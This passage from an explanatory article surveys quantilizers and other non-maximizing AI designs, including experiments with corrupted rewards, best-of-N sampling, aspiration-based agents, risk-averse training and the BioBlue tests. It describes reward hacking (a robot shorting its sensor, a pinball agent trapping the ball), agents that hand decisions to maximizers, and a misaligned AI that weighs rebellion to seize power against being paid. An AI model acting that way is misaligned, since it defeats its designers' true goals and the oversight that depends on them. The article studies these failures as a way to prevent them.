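The guarantee covers one decision, and it can weaken quickly when an agent makes many. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its score. D is uniform over that range. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, it chooses both numbers from 0.875 upward. Under D, both numbers would be that high in only one pair in 64. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the expected cost is 64 times what it would be under D.

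The agent could instead quantilize the pair as a single decision, choosing evenly among the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Only an eighth of these have both numbers above 0.875, so the expected cost is 8 times D's. The average score is about 1.67 instead of 1.875. With n separate decisions, the expected cost can be as high as (1/q)^n times D's. To keep that factor down to 10 over a hundred decisions, q would have to be about 0.977, so the agent could discard only the lowest-scoring 2.3 percent of D each time.

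The problem disappears if each decision carries its own hidden cost and the costs simply add up. Separate quantilizing then multiplies the total by no more than 1/q. Taylor warned against relying on this, because a pattern of actions can do harm even when no single action looks unusual. Her example was an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where D decides each trade by a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the sequence of trades matched the code of a hostile AI, the computer would launch that AI. Each trade has a probability of one half under D, so someone who assumed that costs add up would calculate that the trader was at most twice as costly as tossing coins. But the whole sequence has a probability of only 2^−1,000,000 under D. Taylor did not think that separate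 quantilizing would produce this sequence.

Quantilizing a whole plan at once avoids this but may be impractical for a long one. Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for decisions in sequence. The agent moves among a finite set of states, and its action influences which state comes next. U and the hidden cost both add up over the states it visits, discounted by γ for each step of delay. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it does best against an adversary who decides which states are costly. It maximizes

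E[U] − k × the largest value of (time the policy spends in a state)/(time D spends in that state),

where U is an average over time, weighted by the discount, and time counts in the same way. The second term limits how much more often the agent reaches any state than D would. This ties the penalty to where a series of actions leads, so the agent cannot escape it by taking many small, likely steps to an unlikely place.

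Finding such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* gives a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The method calculates the share of time to spend on each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, be consistent with how actions lead from one state to another, and be zero for states that D never reaches. Within these limits, the method maximizes the agent's guaranteed value, whichever state the adversary makes costly. In each state, the policy then picks actions with probabilities proportional to their shares.

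The method requires a complete model of the states and of how actions lead from one state to another. The states must record whatever makes a history harmful. In the share-trading example, they would have to record the whole file, so there would be more than 2^1,000,000 of them. The method is still correct in theory, but no computer could carry out the calculation.

Kosoy also saw a use for quantilizing repeatedly over short periods. In chess, the system could look a few moves ahead for a position that its user would rate highly but would need luck to reach. By doing this throughout a game, it would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted optimizer. Both the gains and the worst-case harm grow as small departures from D accumulate.

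### Delegating to a maximizer

A satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximizer. MIRI suggested that quantilizers can avoid this problem because handing a decision to a maximizer, though it may be a good way to satisfice, is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegation is rare under D, a quantilizer will rarely delegate, even when a maximizer would score higher on U.

This is true of a single decision, within limits that the cost bound makes exact. If D's people would delegate once in a million decisions and q = 0.01, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The real chance may be close to that limit, because a plan to build a maximizer of U is likely to rank near the top. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one delegation could be as high as

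1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

compared with about 1 percent for the people themselves. One delegation may be enough, since the maximizer can go on acting after the quantilizer has finished. Treating all 10,000 decisions as one plan with the same q would not help. The people would delegate at least once in about 1 percent of such sequences, and dividing that by 0.01 gives a limit of more than 99 percent.

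A quantilizer's design does not discourage handing decisions to a strong optimizer. The only protection is that the people whose behavior D describes rarely do it, and they could do it more often as powerful optimizers become ordinary tools. If they hand over one decision in a thousand, the quantilizer's chance of doing so at q = 0.01 is at most 10 percent per decision. If they hand over one in a hundred, the limit reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

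## Experiments, related designs and evidence from current AI systems

To build a quantilizer, designers need a base distribution D that they can sample from and in which serious harm is rare. The obvious source is human behavior. Designers could record many people carrying out a task, train a model to imitate them, and use the model's probabilities as D.

### Where the base distribution comes from

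The better such a model predicts a person, the less variety a quantilizer has to choose from. If the model gives a probability of 99.9 percent to the person's usual action and a total of 0.1 percent to better ones, a 0.1-quantilizer will still take the usual action 99 percent of the time. A less accurate model would produce a more varied D, but the added variety would come from the model's mistakes, not from anything a trusted person might do.

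One reply is that people often pass over a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it to be bad. Designers could therefore broaden D by combining the model's predictions for slightly different circumstances, for example with the options in another order or with the person having just thought of a random word. Some changes would distort the decision itself, though, such as making the room warmer when the person is deciding whether to take a jacket.

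Designers could also build D without people by giving more probability to actions with a low measured impact. Only the impact measure would then keep harmful actions rare, so the limit on hidden cost would be no more reliable than that measure.

### How much choice a quantilizer has

A more basic objection is that a q-quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimizer limited to log2(1/q) bits of choice. With q = 0.01, that is about 6.6 bits, enough to pick one option out of 100.

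The argument is that a quantilizer and an optimizer with limited output can each roughly match the other. Suppose an optimizer may use only plans that it can write down in n bits. If D favors short descriptions, each of these plans has a probability of very roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n should do about as well as the best of them. Conversely, in a numbered list of plans drawn at random from D, one from the best fraction q will probably turn up within a few times 1/q entries, and writing down its number takes about log2(1/q) bits. An optimizer with that many bits, plus some to describe the list, can pick it out. The critic who made this argument concluded that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI's output, an approach that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

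The equivalence applies to scores on U and holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits. Each extra bit halves q, so ten would raise the limit on hidden cost from 100 times D's to about 100,000 times. Half of the argument also works only if D favors short descriptions, as a distribution over random computer programs does. The objection is a good reason to avoid such a D, because a short program can do something drastic. It is weaker when D describes human behavior, because a dangerous plan can have a short description even if people almost never carry it out.

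### The 2017 test with a faulty reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The paper describes a quantilizer that visits every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. This amounts to quantilizing with a D that gives every state the same probability. The agent is also a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable options.

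Its guarantee depends on good states being plentiful. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let f be the share of faulty states, and suppose that for any threshold t, at least a share 1 − t of the states pay t or more. The chance of picking a faulty state is then at most f/(1 − t), so the agent can expect a true reward of at least

t × (1 − f/(1 − t)).

The best threshold is 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is faulty, the guarantee is about 0.94.

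The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, and one, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9. One faulty tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Everitt and colleagues compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and with a "softmax" version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

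| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizers did much better in most cases, but their results varied widely between runs because each run depended largely on which tile the agent happened to settle on. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so choosing evenly among them should earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are near these figures, but with one goal tile, two of the quantilizers earned far less, which an even choice does not explain. The grid also breaks the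 theorem's assumption, since most of its tiles give very little reward.

The softmax results suggest that randomness alone gives little protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a faulty one. An agent that adds noise to its actions will usually end up in the faulty state, while an agent that chooses evenly between the two states will end up there half the time. A quantilizer whose D was uniform over actions would do no better than the noisy agent, so the set over which D spreads its probability matters as much as the random choice.

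### The 2019 test with human players

Carey used recordings of people playing three simulated games, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever, which Carey counted as a hidden cost.

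Each quantilizer ranked the recordings of human play by the proxy and learned to imitate the best fraction q of them. Quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximizer in all three games. A quantilizer clearly improved on plain imitation of all the recordings only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The comparison with imitation is more important because designers who can already train a system to imitate people safely need a reason to do anything else.

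Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, yet quantilizing did not help there. Carey pointed out that a network only approximates the distribution it is trained to copy. A shortage of data may have made this worse. The best 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four games, compared with about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings.

### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

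Carey could tell which q worked because the true scores were available. Designers of a real system would have to set q without them, and one proposal is to base q on the proxy's measured reliability. They would draw ordinary plans from D, have people rate the results, and compare the proxy's estimates with ratings that were not used to train it. This gives an upper limit on the proxy's average error over D.

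As in Taylor's analysis, the agent then picks the way of choosing that does best under the worst errors the limit allows. Often the result is an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also discards the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain. So far the evidence for this rule consists of proofs and artificial examples. Designers using it would also be constantly tempted to lower q a little further for better results.

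### Best-of-N sampling and drift penalties

Language models make D much easier to obtain, because a model already assigns a probability to every possible output. Designers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many outputs, scoring them with a separate reward model and choosing at random from the top fraction. Best-of-N sampling, which is simpler, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

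The output that it keeps is one of the N draws, so its hidden cost cannot exceed the hidden costs of all N added together. Each draw has the same expected cost as any other output of the model. Therefore

E[c | best of N] ≤ N × E[c | D].

This limit holds however badly the scoring function is flawed, and a quantilizer with q = 1/N obeys the same one. With N = 10 and no ties, best-of-N keeps an output that on average scores higher than about 91 percent of the model's outputs, compared with 95 percent for a 0.1-quantilizer. Both methods inherit the faults of D. If the model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a hundred times, best-of-100 could give such an answer more than 60 percent of the time.

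Developers also train models directly to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments, and commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If P is the trained model's distribution, training aims to maximize

E[U | P] − β × Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/D(a)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift as an average. It can stay small even if one rare output becomes vastly more common. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under D, and training raises it to 5 percent while leaving the proportions among the other outputs unchanged. The drift is about 0.49. A 0.5-quantilizer drifts further, by 0.69, yet it never makes any output more than twice as likely. The trained model has made one output 50,000 times as likely, and if all the hidden cost lies there, the expected hidden cost has grown 50,000-fold.

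Training would produce this result if the reward model scored the rare output about 10.9β above all the others. Limiting the range of the reward restores a cap, since no output can then become more than e^(range/β) times as likely. But with a range of 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. A drift penalty gives better protection when extremely harmful outputs are also extremely rare under D, because the reward must then be very large to outweigh the penalty. A quantilizer only needs the average harm under D to be low.

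### Agents that aim for a target

A quantilizer still prefers a higher U to a lower one. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, has developed "aspiration-based" agents, which try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. Exceeding the target counts as a failure for these agents, but not for a satisficer.

The agent needs a model of how its actions lead from one state to another. It works backward from the end of the task to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action. It can meet any target between the limits for its starting state. At each step, it gives every available action its own target, as close to the current target as that action's limits allow. It then picks one action whose target is no higher than the current target and another whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at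 random, with probabilities that make their average target equal the current one. Once it sees which state it has reached, it sets a new target at the same relative position between that state's limits as the chosen action's target had between that action's limits.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples at a market. It always gets there in time if it walks, but only with a probability of 2/3 if it takes public transportation. Its expected number of apples can be anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks, from 2 to 4 if it rides, and 0 if it stays home. With a target of 1, it could toss a fair coin to decide whether to stay home or ride and buy one pack, since ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. With a target of 4, it could walk. Because 4 is a third of the way from 3 to 6, it would buy two packs with a probability of 1/3 and one pack otherwise, bringing home either 3 or 6 apples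 each time but 4 on average.

The same arithmetic lets an agent meet its target by mixing extremes, which is also a problem for range-seeking agents. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent tasked with restoring the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To prevent this, the project has the agent choose moderate actions at every step. Usually only a few policies maximize a quantity, while many give it a particular average, so designers can add safety criteria and still meet the target. For example, the agent could prefer policies that change little in its environment or that keep its total from varying much.

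*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. With two quantities, the algorithm finds three reference policies whose expected results form a triangle, and it can reach any target inside the triangle by mixing them. The computation needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Quantilizing over whole policies is much harder, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

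The guarantee assumes a correct model with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. It covers only the quantities the designers chose to measure. A quantilizer also limits harms that nobody thought to measure, provided they are rare under D, but an aspiration-based agent has no D and no comparable limit. Its only protection against such harms is the added safety criteria, which are also proxies.

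### Agents that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from a research organization, proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its running example uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. Such an agent prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the utilities are 0.33 and 0.316.

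Risk aversion is meant to make a misaligned system prefer payment to rebellion. Suppose rebellion gives the agent a 50 percent chance of seizing vast wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Since its utility never exceeds 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the agent believes there is a 51 percent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe. But an agent that is too risk-averse may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

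When a reader raised quantilizers, Forethought replied that its proposal is compatible with expected utility maximization and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-N sampling partly solves that problem for short outputs, but it is still hard to use for choosing long plans of action. Training for risk aversion does not require a base distribution D. Developers can offer a system real gambles, calculate which choice the formula favors and reward that choice. The essay also argues that systems would have little reason to abandon these preferences, since they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. If the agent rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects all of them together, so repetition does not make it less cautious, whereas repetition can weaken a quantilizer's guarantee.

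The drawback of this consistency is that the agent remains a maximizer with a bounded utility. It will rebel if it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it, and Forethought accepts that the method would not restrain a system powerful enough to be nearly certain of success. The caution it learns from small gambles in training must also carry over to a real opportunity to seize power. Forethought reports that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes.

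### Language models with bounded targets

Special designs would be less necessary if language models reliably stopped at "enough" when their instructions called for it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model played simple text games for 100 steps, with ten runs of each game, and had access to the full record of its earlier actions and rewards.

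In one game, the two models had to keep a fluctuating level close to a target, as a body regulates its temperature. Both largely succeeded, but they had much more trouble regulating two independent levels. In some runs they managed both for dozens of steps and then drove one far above its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. It gained one point for each unit consumed but lost ten for each unit above the target. By the end it was consuming around 300 units in a typical step and incurring a penalty of more than 100,000 points.

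In another game, the task was to make balanced progress on two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on both evenly at first and then put everything into the first goal, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure and did not report how often each kind occurred. Both models are also far less capable than those of late 2026. The runaway behavior made the rewards worse, so a maximizer of those rewards would not have behaved this way, even though the behavior looks like maximization. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models slipped into continuing the pattern of their own recent actions. They note that the games do not require the full history, so repeating the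 tests without it would test this directly.
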